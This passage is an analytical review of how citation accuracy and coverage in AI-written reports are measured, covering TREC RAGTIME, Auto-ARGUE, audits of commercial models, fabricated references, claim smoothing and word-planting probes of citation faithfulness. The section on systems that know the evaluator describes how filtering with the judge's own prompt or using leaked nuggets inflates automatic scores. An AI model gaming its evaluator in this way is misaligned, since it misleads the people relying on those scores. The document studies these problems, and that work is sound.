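The support judgments also have a large gap. An error in assigning work to the assessors left 7,961 of the 25,032 judgments (32 percent) undone, although one passage of the overview calls unjudged citations rare. Lawrie and colleagues had GPT-5 mini fill these in. On a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had judged, the model's precision was 0.815 and its recall 0.814. Lawrie and colleagues say this is similar to their own agreement with the assessors on a few judgments they checked.

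To see how much the filled-in labels mattered, they rescored the runs twice, once counting every missing judgment as support (optimistic) and once counting none (pessimistic). On sentence support, the published ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.91 with the pessimistic version and only 0.48 with the optimistic version. They conclude that GPT-5 mini was very strict. The sample suggests otherwise, because the model's precision and recall were nearly equal. If both figures are for the label "supported", it accepted about as many pairs as people did. Either way, small differences between runs on the "human" scores mean little.

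### Human and automatic scores

*Auto-ARGUE* (Walden, Mason and colleagues, 2025) automates the framework. An LLM judge, here Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, is given a few worked examples and answers the questions that require reading, such as whether a document supports a sentence. The software looks up the rest, such as whether the sentence has a citation at all. People can still supply the nuggets, as they did for RAGTIME.

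The table compares the two kinds of scores for five runs on the short reports. Nugget coverage is the share of nuggets a report answers.

| Run | Sentence support, people | Sentence support, Auto-ARGUE | Nugget coverage, people | Nugget coverage, Auto-ARGUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible, the version people rated best for support | 0.643 | 0.934 | 0.178 | 0.347 |
| organizers' baseline | 0.550 | 0.771 | 0.227 | 0.498 |
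| NC State, "round robin" | 0.312 | 0.732 | 0.232 | 0.426 |
| Democritus University of Thrace, "pybm25" | 0.475 | 0.971 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| Central South University, "v1" | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.223 |

The run from Thrace is a real example similar to the councillor's report. Auto-ARGUE found support for 97 percent of the run's sentences, but the assessors found none of the nuggets in it.

The overview's text gives 0.227 as the best human score for coverage, but its table lists 0.232 for the NC State run. The lower figure belongs to the run with the best F1, which combines support and coverage, so the authors may have copied it from the top row. The human F1 scores also look wrong. The harmonic mean of 0.550 and 0.227 is 0.32, but the table gives 0.145. Averaging over requests can lower F1 somewhat, but the other runs are also at half the expected value or less, so the factor of 2 in the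 formula may have been left out. That wouldn't change the order of the runs.

Coverage is low by either method, but the human and automatic figures aren't directly comparable. Human assessors count a nugget only if the sentence that answers it is also supported by its citations. Auto-ARGUE seems to apply a looser rule, since it credited the Central South run with 22 percent of the nuggets but found almost no sentences that all of their citations supported. That team used more than three citations per sentence in its short reports, so one bad citation could easily disqualify a sentence that answered a nugget. The human scores therefore leave out some information that the reports contain but cite poorly.

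On sentence support, the assessors' ranking of the runs had a Kendall correlation of 0.663 with Auto-ARGUE's. Ties aside, this means the two methods put about 83 percent of all pairs of runs in the same order. The correlation was 0.549 for coverage and 0.622 for F1. These correlations are high enough to be useful for telling a good system from a bad one. They may overstate the agreement between the methods when comparing two good systems, because very weak runs are easy to rank and raise the overall correlation. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case in which the correlation between human and automatic rankings fell from 0.89 over 75 systems to 0.51 over the best 20.

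Auto-ARGUE's results can also shift between versions. When Li and colleagues repeated the original test of nugget recall on the NeuCLIR reports, they got a correlation of 0.63 with human judgments, down from 0.73 in the first paper. After consulting the original team, they attributed the difference to randomness in the LLM and later, stricter versions of the software.

The long reports have only automatic scores. Their best coverage was 0.644, compared with 0.500 for the short reports, a fairly modest gain for five times the space. Lawrie and colleagues' tables don't clearly support their claim that systems are more likely to make things up as reports get longer. Of the ten long runs with the best F1, seven had higher sentence support than their short versions, two had lower support, and one had the same.

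### Why reports miss so much

The length limit explains some of the low coverage. A 2,000-character report that has to answer 16 nuggets has about 125 characters for each, enough for one short sentence. A system also can't always predict from the request which nuggets assessors will choose.

The retrieved documents matter too, because a system can't report what its search didn't find. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) combined 15 search set-ups with several programs for writing reports, and compared the nuggets in the retrieved documents with those in the finished text. Searches that covered more nuggets led to reports that covered more. A standard count of relevant documents predicted report coverage less well. If ten articles describe the same court verdict, all ten are relevant, but nine add almost nothing. The link between search coverage and report coverage was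 weaker for systems that search again to fill gaps in what they have found, since these can partly make up for a poor first search.

### Is citation accuracy nearly solved?

Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks, while coverage still needs work. Their human scores don't support the claim about accuracy. In the run with the best sentence support, 36 percent of sentences failed. The median sentence support across the 47 multilingual runs was 0.432, so more than half of the sentences failed in a typical run.

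The human scores may make the problem look worse than it is, but this falls well short of supporting their conclusion that it is nearly solved. Sentence support is a harsh measure, and a sentence can fail it because of one superfluous citation or a minor detail. Many of the failed sentences would probably satisfy a reader who opened the pages. A third of the labels also came from a model that may have been too strict. The automatic scores fit the optimistic conclusion much better, but some of the highest came from a system that had used the evaluator's own test on its sentences.

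### Systems that know the evaluator

That system is Crucible, the source of the best-supported run. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe how it works:

1. A language model summarizes retrieved documents and writes its own nuggets from them.
2. The system merges questions that mean the same and keeps the 20 most promising nuggets.
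3. It searches the documents for a passage that answers each nugget and condenses the passage into one sentence, with that document as its only citation.
4. An optional check puts the sentence and the document to the same prompt that Auto-ARGUE uses to judge support, and discards sentences that fail. It can also check that the sentence answers the nugget.
5. The system joins the best sentences into a report.

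On the NeuCLIR requests, the checks raised citation support from 0.595 to 0.932, as measured by Auto-ARGUE. Dietz and colleagues read some of the output and concluded that the earlier citations hadn't been wrong. The checks favoured sentences that the document explicitly supports, which helps the reader. Dietz and colleagues left open whether Crucible had solved citation support or the field needed a more precise measure of it.

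The RAGTIME results help to answer this. Dietz, Li and colleagues, in *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025*, explain that all but one of their submitted runs used Auto-ARGUE's prompt as a filter. The exception, "ansR-bare-conf", can be compared with "ansR-conf", a similar run with the filter for citations:

| Sentence support | Without the filter | With the filter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-ARGUE | 0.827 | 0.946 | 0.119 |
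| people | 0.487 | 0.541 | 0.054 |

The filter also improved the citations as judged by humans, but by less than half as much as it improved the automatic scores. This comparison rests on only one pair of runs, and a difference of 0.054 is small given the missing labels.

Circularity, in which a system uses the test it will later be scored with, doesn't explain most of the gap between Auto-ARGUE's scores and people's. Auto-ARGUE also scored Crucible's unfiltered run 0.34 higher than people did, and NC State's run 0.42 higher. It gave higher sentence support scores than people did to all but one of the runs that both scored.

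In *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026), the Crucible team studied circularity by giving their system progressively more information about the evaluation and measuring the effect with Auto-ARGUE on 19 NeuCLIR requests. Filtering with the evaluator's citation prompt raised citation support by 18 to 20 percent. In another version, replacing Crucible's own nuggets with the assessors' secret ones raised nugget recall by 44 to 59 percent. With both the prompts and the nuggets, the system scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure.

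Dietz and colleagues don't regard these near-perfect scores as real achievements. When they compared two reports on one request, an ordinary one and one written with all the inside knowledge, they couldn't agree which had more relevant facts, but one of them found the second report's citations more trustworthy.

Having the exact nuggets is an extreme case, but a system can guess some of them without any leak. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible generated the question of how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson, which was also on the assessors' list. This is a good result, because working out what the reader needs to know is part of writing a report. But a system gets the same score whether it worked out the question from the request or got it from the evaluator.

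They also offer evidence from TREC 2025 that the filter misled the automatic judge. In RAGTIME, Auto-ARGUE gave nearly the same scores to several filtered versions of Crucible, whereas human assessors in a separate TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation gave such versions scores from 0.59 to 0.80. This argument looks weaker now that RAGTIME's human scores are available, because the four corresponding versions also scored nearly the same there, between 0.541 and 0.559. The contrast may come from the two tracks' different documents and scoring rules.

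Organizers can protect a test by keeping its prompts and nuggets secret and running the evaluation themselves, but other researchers then can't check the scores or reuse the test. NIST's data page for the *2025 RAGTIME Track* (2025) offers the annotations for each run, including citation correctness and nugget assignments. These make the published scores easier to check, but a developer could also use them to tune a new system to the same requests. Dietz and colleagues recommend platforms that run software on hidden data. Under the proposal for TREC Auto-Judge, a track that tests automatic judges, organizers would collect the judges as working programs, so they could test the same judge again on reports written to fool it.

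### Nuggets written by a model

Writing nuggets by hand takes a lot of work because assessors have to read many documents on each new subject. Li and colleagues built DoGMaTiQ to write them automatically. A language model summarizes each retrieved document and writes one to six questions with answers. The software then merges questions with the same meaning. For example, one document may give the height of the Statue of Liberty as 305 feet and another as 93 metres, and both become accepted answers to a single question. Finally, a classifier scores the questions on 19 criteria, such as clarity and fit with the reader's goal, and keeps the best 20.

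They tested the nuggets by comparing rankings of the RAGTIME runs by nugget coverage:

| Nuggets | Matching of nuggets to reports | Kendall correlation with the fully human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| written by people | Auto-ARGUE | 0.578 |
| DoGMaTiQ | Auto-ARGUE | 0.505 |
| GINGER, an earlier system | Auto-ARGUE | 0.421 |
| a random 20 of DoGMaTiQ's candidates | Auto-ARGUE | 0.372 |

Auto-ARGUE disagreed with people almost as much when it used human nuggets as when it used automatic ones. When Auto-ARGUE did the matching in both cases, system rankings based on DoGMaTiQ's automatic nuggets had a correlation of 0.734 with those based on human nuggets. Scores on single requests varied much more, so automatic nuggets are better suited to comparing systems over many requests than to judging one report.

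These results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the nuggets. With Llama 3.3, the correlation with the ranking from human nuggets dropped from 0.734 to 0.319. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to circularity. Ten of the RAGTIME runs came from Crucible, which also used Llama and wrote its nuggets in much the same way, and the Llama nuggets greatly inflated those runs' scores. Changing the evaluator's model removed the problem for this set of runs. It would probably return, as Li and colleagues point out, if a team entered a Claude-based version of Crucible, so an evaluator can't rely on one model for long.

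Other automatic judges have done worse. Dietz and Yang, in *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, give the results of a 2026 competition to reproduce the official ranking of TREC 2025 systems. The organizers' entry, Auto-ARGUE's F1, had a correlation of 0.636 with that ranking, and Dietz and Yang's best fully automatic judge had 0.390. A naive length baseline had 0.222, better than seven of the other entries.

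The same competition had a report-writing task, which Auto-ARGUE scored using human nuggets. The winning version of Crucible copied sentences word for word from the documents, without using the evaluator's prompts, and got 0.965 for sentence support and 0.470 for coverage. A version that used the same nuggets but paraphrased the passages got 0.684 and 0.425. Neither measure reflects whether the copied sentences make a readable report.

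### The 2026 evaluations

For 2026, the RAGTIME organizers planned to replace Arabic with Spanish, drop the English-only reports and add a task in which systems predict the questions a report should answer. Assessors would match these predictions to their own nuggets. This would separate knowing what to look for from finding it, two skills that a coverage score combines.

The results of RAGTIME 2026 don't appear to be public yet, but teams in TREC's 2026 track on retrieval-augmented generation began reporting theirs in November. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) gives track-wide figures for the share of vital nuggets (those assessors consider essential) that systems covered. For one batch of 25 requests, the median was 0.488 with nuggets written by people and 0.155 with automatic ones. The best scores were much closer, at 0.729 and 0.666. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) reports that one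 system's vital coverage was 0.461 by human assessment and 0.077 by the automatic method.

A coverage score therefore means little unless the reader knows which nuggets and matching method produced it. If a system covers 46 percent of the essential information by one count and 8 percent by another, it may be mediocre or very poor, and the only way to find out is to read its reports against both lists of questions.

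## How often do the citations of current AI systems hold up?

AI systems that search the web mostly cite real, relevant pages, but those pages often don't support the sentences that cite them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, published in May 2026, Onweller and colleagues found that at least 94 percent of the links from commercial models worked, but the linked pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims. Failure rates in other audits from 2025 and 2026 range from under 1 percent to over 90 percent, largely because the audits measure different things.

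### Three tests for each citation

Onweller and colleagues took research questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. Each of 14 models searched the web and wrote a report with links. A parser, which follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model, then divided the report into sentences and paired each sentence with the links cited for it. If a sentence had no citation, the parser gave it the next citation in the same passage. Software fetched the cited pages and put each pair through three tests:

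- The link works if the software can read the page. Missing pages, blocked pages and pages that take too long to load all fail.
- The page is relevant if an LLM judge finds that it covers the topic of the sentence.
- The page supports the claim if an LLM judge finds that it backs the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence, or is at least consistent with them.

| Model | Questions with a cited report | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
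|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
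| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

Some newer models scored lower on support than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. The three open models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B) failed to produce a cited report for most questions, so their other scores are based on less data.

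The paper gives the number of questions as 130, but the percentages in the second column don't fit that number. For example, Pixtral Large succeeded on 16.7 percent of its questions, and no whole number out of 130 gives that figure. All the success rates fit 30 questions per model, or a multiple of 30. If each model answered only 30 questions, a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

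### How the method affects the scores

Most of the scoring rules probably lower the support scores. One rule has the parser test uncited sentences against the next cited source. Suppose a report on Tarnwick has three sentences: the town has lost several public buildings, the library was the best loved of them, and it burned down in 1968. Only the last has a citation. If the model meant the citation only for the fire, the first two will probably fail even though the citation is fine. The rule is reasonable because people often cite once for several sentences, but research reports contain many introductory and summarizing sentences that no single page states. The rule can also raise the score when the next source happens to support an uncited sentence.

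The judge also checks each source separately, so a sentence that needs two sources together fails against each one, as it would under RAGTIME's sentence support.

A test of support should count a citation as a failure if the fact is missing from the cited page. Counting uncertain cases as failures lowers the score, and accepting facts that are merely consistent with the page raises it. Dead and blocked pages have little effect, since they make up at most 6 percent of the links from any commercial model.

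Shortened page texts could affect the scores much more. The judge of relevance receives only the first 5,000 characters of a page, or roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't specify whether the judge of support has the same limit. If it does, any fact past that point counts as missing, and the scores could be far too low.

The judge's mistakes could raise or lower the scores. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they don't report how often it was wrong. One LLM judge that Leung and colleagues tested rejected 18 percent of supported claims. If Onweller's judge did the same and made no other errors, a true support rate of 72 percent would be measured as 59 percent, which is what GPT-5.2 scored.

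The scores therefore probably underestimate how often a careful reader would accept a citation. They are more useful for comparing models, because all models were scored by the same rules, but a model that cites once per paragraph is still likely to lose more points than one that cites after every sentence.

### Search summaries and news answers

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, do much better than this in one audit and about as badly in another. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (May 2026) concludes that the Overviews cite credible sources but that nearly one in nine of their claims is unsupported.

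The start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times* on 4,326 searches. According to Search Engine Land, the searches came from SimpleQA, a benchmark for factual accuracy. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85 percent of the answers were correct with Google's Gemini 2 model, and 91 percent with Gemini 3 in February 2026. But the linked pages didn't fully support 37 percent of the correct answers with Gemini 2, and 56 percent with Gemini 3. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54 percent to 40 percent. Google said the study has "serious holes".

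Oumi also reports that about half of the Overviews contained facts their cited sources didn't support. Oumi counted whole answers, so this is compatible with one unsupported claim in nine. If every Overview made six claims, and each claim had a one-in-nine chance of lacking support, about half of the Overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim. The two audits may also have used questions of different difficulty.

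In the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31 percent had serious sourcing problems, and 20 percent had major accuracy errors. Gemini had significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, which the EBU attributes largely to poor sourcing. Errors were somewhat less common than in an earlier BBC study.

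These rates are again for whole answers, so they should be higher than rates for single claims, and they describe assistants from 2025. Broadcasters have a stake in how AI companies use their reporting, though their journalists are well placed to notice when an answer misrepresents a story.

### Fabricated references

Some citations fail because the cited work doesn't exist, which is common when models write references from memory. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models without search tools for scholarly references and looked the references up in three databases. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The true fabrication rates are a little lower, since a check of 75 references classed as fabricated found that 8 were real. Every model did worse when asked for recent work than when asked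 for seminal work, probably because older, well-known papers appear more often in training data.

Onweller and colleagues also mention fabrication rates of 11 to 57 percent, for which they cite *CiteAudit* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026). But *CiteAudit* tests tools for detecting fake references and doesn't measure how often models produce them. The range matches Naser's results, so Onweller and colleagues seem to have cited the wrong paper.

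Fabrication is much rarer when a system can search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, from April 2026, checked the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of the addresses didn't open, and 3 to 13 percent also had no saved copy in the Wayback Machine, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model made them up. The worst result came from Google's research agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cited an average of 113 addresses per question. OpenAI's agent cited 41 per question, and only 3.5 percent of those had neither a live page nor a saved copy.

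More links worked in the test by Onweller and colleagues than in the April audit, even though only the later test counted blocked pages as failures. One likely reason is that the April audit used answers that other researchers had already collected from older models, so some pages had had time to disappear.

Links that don't open are also easy to fix. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking links, the share that didn't open fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a real reference can still be irrelevant. *BizSage* (September 2026), a paper on an AI system for business research, examined twenty literature surveys from each of several research agents. One agent had only five fabricated references, but about 40 percent of its valid ones came from unrelated fields.

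In published papers, fabricated references are rarer still. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched several large databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so they measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before ChatGPT's release. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, a collection of working papers mainly in the social sciences and law. If the trend continued, these four collections gained about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025.

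These rates are far below Naser's because people wrote or checked many of the references in the papers. Zhao and colleagues also looked only for titles that don't exist, so a real title with invented authors would pass. The fabricated references were spread thinly over many papers. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) shows a similar pattern. Its test set has 807 citations from 647 papers that ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, rejected for fabricated references. With little more than one per paper, they are hard for a reviewer to notice. Zhao and colleagues also traced fabricated references from bioRxiv preprints to the journal versions and found that 85 percent were still there.

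Automatic detectors aren't yet accurate enough to count such rare errors. On real papers, Yuan and colleagues' own detector found 95 percent of the fake references but also flagged 5 percent of the genuine ones. If 1 percent of the references in a collection were fake, about five in six of the references it flagged would be genuine. GPT-5.2 flagged 48 percent of the genuine references. The count also depends on the definition of "fake", which for Yuan and colleagues includes real papers cited with the wrong authors or venue.

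### Search depth

One might expect an agent that searches more to cite better. Onweller and colleagues tested this by giving two models different limits on tool calls, such as searches. The table shows the share of claims that the cited pages supported:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
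| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

At every depth, at least 92 percent of the links worked and at least 92 percent of the pages were relevant. Support fell by an average of 42 percentage points, which the paper reports as 42 percent. The drop was 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 points for Opus 4.6, or 79 and 28 percent of their starting scores.

The paper doesn't give the number of claims behind each score. The first and last scores for Opus could come from as few as 5 and 19 claims respectively, too few to rule out chance, although the steady decline between them suggests a real effect. The evidence for GPT-5.4 is stronger. If all three tests covered the same claims, its percentages at 10 and 150 calls require at least 98 and 120 claims respectively.

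GPT-5.4's results in the depth experiment, however, are hard to reconcile with its score in the main test. It scored 48 percent in the main test, where the paper reports that frontier models made 73 to 211 tool calls. In the depth experiment, it scored that well only with a limit of 2 calls, and with a limit of 10 it had already dropped to 46 percent. Different questions might explain the gap.

Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information makes it harder for a model to report facts accurately. But the reports probably changed too. With two tool calls, a model can make a few safe claims from the first pages it finds. With more, it can write a longer report with more detailed claims and more sentences that combine several sources, which the scoring rules penalize. The number of supported claims can also rise while their share falls. If GPT-5.4 had 11 supported claims out of 14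 at two calls and 45 out of 98 at ten, which would fit the percentages, it would have made about four times as many supported claims with ten calls, along with far more unsupported ones.

### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

A report can have good citations for its details and still draw conclusions that its sources don't justify. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this smoothing. In one of its examples, a report states that a method for training a shared model across institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences in their data. The cited papers show that the method helps, but that its performance still falls as the differences grow.

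Their October 2026 study covers several models newer than those Onweller and colleagues tested. For each main conclusion in a report, one LLM agent looks for supporting evidence in all the documents the report cites, and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts the conclusion. A judge then compares the conclusion with both sets of evidence and gives a score from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. These are the results on ResearcherBench, a set of research questions, with about 400 to 450 conclusions per system:

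| System | Material smoothing (3 or more) | Severe smoothing (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST, an open research agent | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

DR Tulu's training included a reward for citing sources that support its claims, but this evidently didn't prevent smoothing. Such a reward checks each statement against its own citations, so it can miss contrary evidence in a document cited elsewhere in the report.

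The judge is probably somewhat too strict. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions, and one of them gave 3 or more to only 62 percent of those the judge had scored 3 or more. The two people gave the same score 58 percent of the time, so the exact boundary between a fair summary and an exaggerated one is partly subjective. The large gap between Gemini and the GPT models is much harder to explain by subjectivity.

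One cause of smoothing seems to be that the agents hardly read their sources. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened only 19 percent of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. Luna relied mostly on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which rarely have room for a study's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had both models write the reports again, with the full text of the cited documents, with instructions to match each conclusion to the strength of the evidence, or with both. The table shows how often material smoothing occurred:

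| What the model received | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| web search, as before | 29% | 61% |
| web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| full documents | 23% | 51% |
| full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Citations improved with full documents, so too much information may not be what harms them. Within a single system, reports that cited more documents also had no more smoothing than others. GPT-5.4's citations got worse with more tool calls, perhaps because it gathered more snippets without reading more pages, but neither study tested this explanation.

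## Does a supporting citation show where the model got the claim?

A cited page can support a sentence even if the model wrote the sentence from memory and matched the page to it afterwards. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) suspect that models do this post-rationalization superficially, for example by looking for a passage that contains the words of the answer.

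Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for supporting pages, so their citations can't show what the answer was based on. In other systems, the model writes the citations along with the answer. Those citations could reflect the passages it used, and Wallat and colleagues tested whether they do.

### Planting a few words

They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. The probe has four steps:

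1. The model answers a question from five passages and marks which words each citation covers, typically about four tokens.
2. The researchers copy those words into a passage that the model didn't cite for them.
3. The model answers the question again, with the doctored passage in its input.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the doctored passage for the same words.

In one case, the model answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited passages 1 and 2. When the researchers added his name to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and ran the model again, it cited that passage as well as passages 1 and 2.

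| Passage that received the words | Second answers that still contained the words | Of these, answers that cited the doctored passage |
|---|---|---|
| from an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| judged relevant by the model but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's abstract gives the middle result as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", but the probe instead measured how often the model cited a doctored passage. In the *Rocky* example the two original citations were still there, and the model may well have used both passages. The percentages also leave out the 30 to 37 percent of second answers that no longer contained the original words. Counting those answers as failed plantings would give rates of 9, 39 and 35 percent.

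Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the doctored passages were useless as sources by giving the model nothing else to read. In the middle group, the model produced the original words in 57 of 273 cases, compared with 111 when it had the passages it had first cited. The doctored passages were clearly worse sources, but even the original ones led to the same words less than half of the time, so the model's wording is too unstable for a clean comparison.

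### A repetition with a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the probe in September 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the doctored passage only by dropping its original citation. They copied the four consecutive words with the most characters from each sentence.

In one example, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary.

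They also added a control, which is the same run without the planted words. The effect of the planting is the difference between the two:

Effect = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

Their main measure plants words in a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited. The control for this measure has to be zero, because without the planted words the input is identical to the original. The model always picked the most probable next token, so the same input gives the same answer with the same citations.

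The control matters much more when the words are planted in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. The researchers chose the passage because it was cited, so the rate of citing it anywhere in the answer is 100 percent without planting. With planting, the rates in the second answer are 79 to 90 percent, which would suggest widespread post-rationalization if there were no control. On Natural Questions, 69 of 69 answers cited the passage before the planting and 58 of 69 afterwards, so the planting made citations to it less common.

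When they counted only citations for the sentence whose words they had copied, the rate in the control fell to almost zero, and planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points. The control therefore discredits the loose count but not the 55 percent from Command R+, because Wallat and colleagues also looked at citations for the specific words.

Commercial systems usually choose tokens with some randomness, so a control for them needs repeated runs. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 write new answers from exactly the same search results, and whether it cited a particular page changed in 15 percent of cases. That is as large as the effects Khan and Bhuyan measured, so a single rerun of such a system wouldn't be enough to distinguish a planted effect from chance.

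### Agents trained to give right answers

Khan and Bhuyan compared the base model with three search agents that other groups had trained from it by reinforcement learning. The agents' rewards depend on whether the final answer is right, and R-Search also gets rewards for steps in its search. None of them gets a reward for citing the passage it used. The table shows how often the citation moved to the doctored passage on the main measure:

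| Model | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Search-R1 | 12.8% | 13.4% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| ReSearch | 14.1% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| R-Search | 14.7% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 5.9% |

Their summary figure of one citation in seven fits the base model on Natural Questions and HAGRID. The rate was one in eleven on QAMPARI and about one in 35 on RAGTruth, which uses general web pages instead of Wikipedia.

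Training did not detectably improve results on any dataset. The only statistically clear change was for the worse: R-Search was 3.0 points above the base model on RAGTruth (95 percent interval 1.2 to 4.8).

The study could reliably detect changes of about 7 points, which on Natural Questions and HAGRID would mean halving the rate. The interval for Search-R1 on Natural Questions runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

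The agents were also unused to the test conditions, because they had learned to search in several rounds but here got five fixed passages and a strict citation format. An agent that chooses its own sources might cite them differently. Search-R1 also declined to answer 42 percent of the questions from Natural Questions, compared with 30 percent for the base model, so its rate comes from a narrower selection of questions.

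Still, one would expect this result from a reward that ignores citations. In *Chaining the Evidence*, a reward for answers alone even reduced the number of facts that an agent's cited pages supported. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the probe in training, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words. That seems worth trying, but their planted words always come at the end of a passage. A model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray phrases there, without getting better at citing what it used.

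### What a moved citation shows

Suppose a model reads "The library opened in 1931" in a passage about Tarnwick's library and repeats the sentence in its answer. It then cites the passage with the most similar wording, which is the right one. If a researcher copies the sentence into a passage about the town's bridges, the model may cite that passage instead. This would show that the model chooses citations by matching words, but not that the year came from memory or that the first citation was wrong.

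The model may also just be following its instructions. Khan and Bhuyan told it to answer only from the passages, and the doctored passage contains words planted from the answer. They acknowledge this explanation but haven't checked by hand how often it applies.

The probe can also make the opposite error and count an unfaithful citation as faithful. A model could recall the year from memory and then read the passages carefully to find one that confirms it. Its citation would not move when the researcher plants the words. So the share of citations that move could be higher or lower than the share that are unfaithful.

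Other things besides reliance can affect a citation as well. In pairs of pages that both support the same fact, Selvam and Ghosh rewrote one page either as continuous prose or with headings and lists. The structured version received about 0.5 more citations per answer, on top of an average of 2.7, while citations to the other page hardly changed. (The two versions also differed somewhat in wording, so layout may not be the whole cause.)

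Some evidence from inside a model suggests that citing depends on shallow matching. *How Do LLMs Cite?* ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on each question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. It then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how strongly the model favored starting a citation over ending the sentence.

One document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the question asked for Uganda's capital. The values at the word "Uganda" in the question were enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. The model seems to mark at that word that the name also occurs in the document. The values at the answer were not among the most important, which suggests that citing may run in parallel with answering. But this is a hypothesis, because the researchers didn't trace how the model produced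 its answers and studied only one model.

### Changing the fact in the passages

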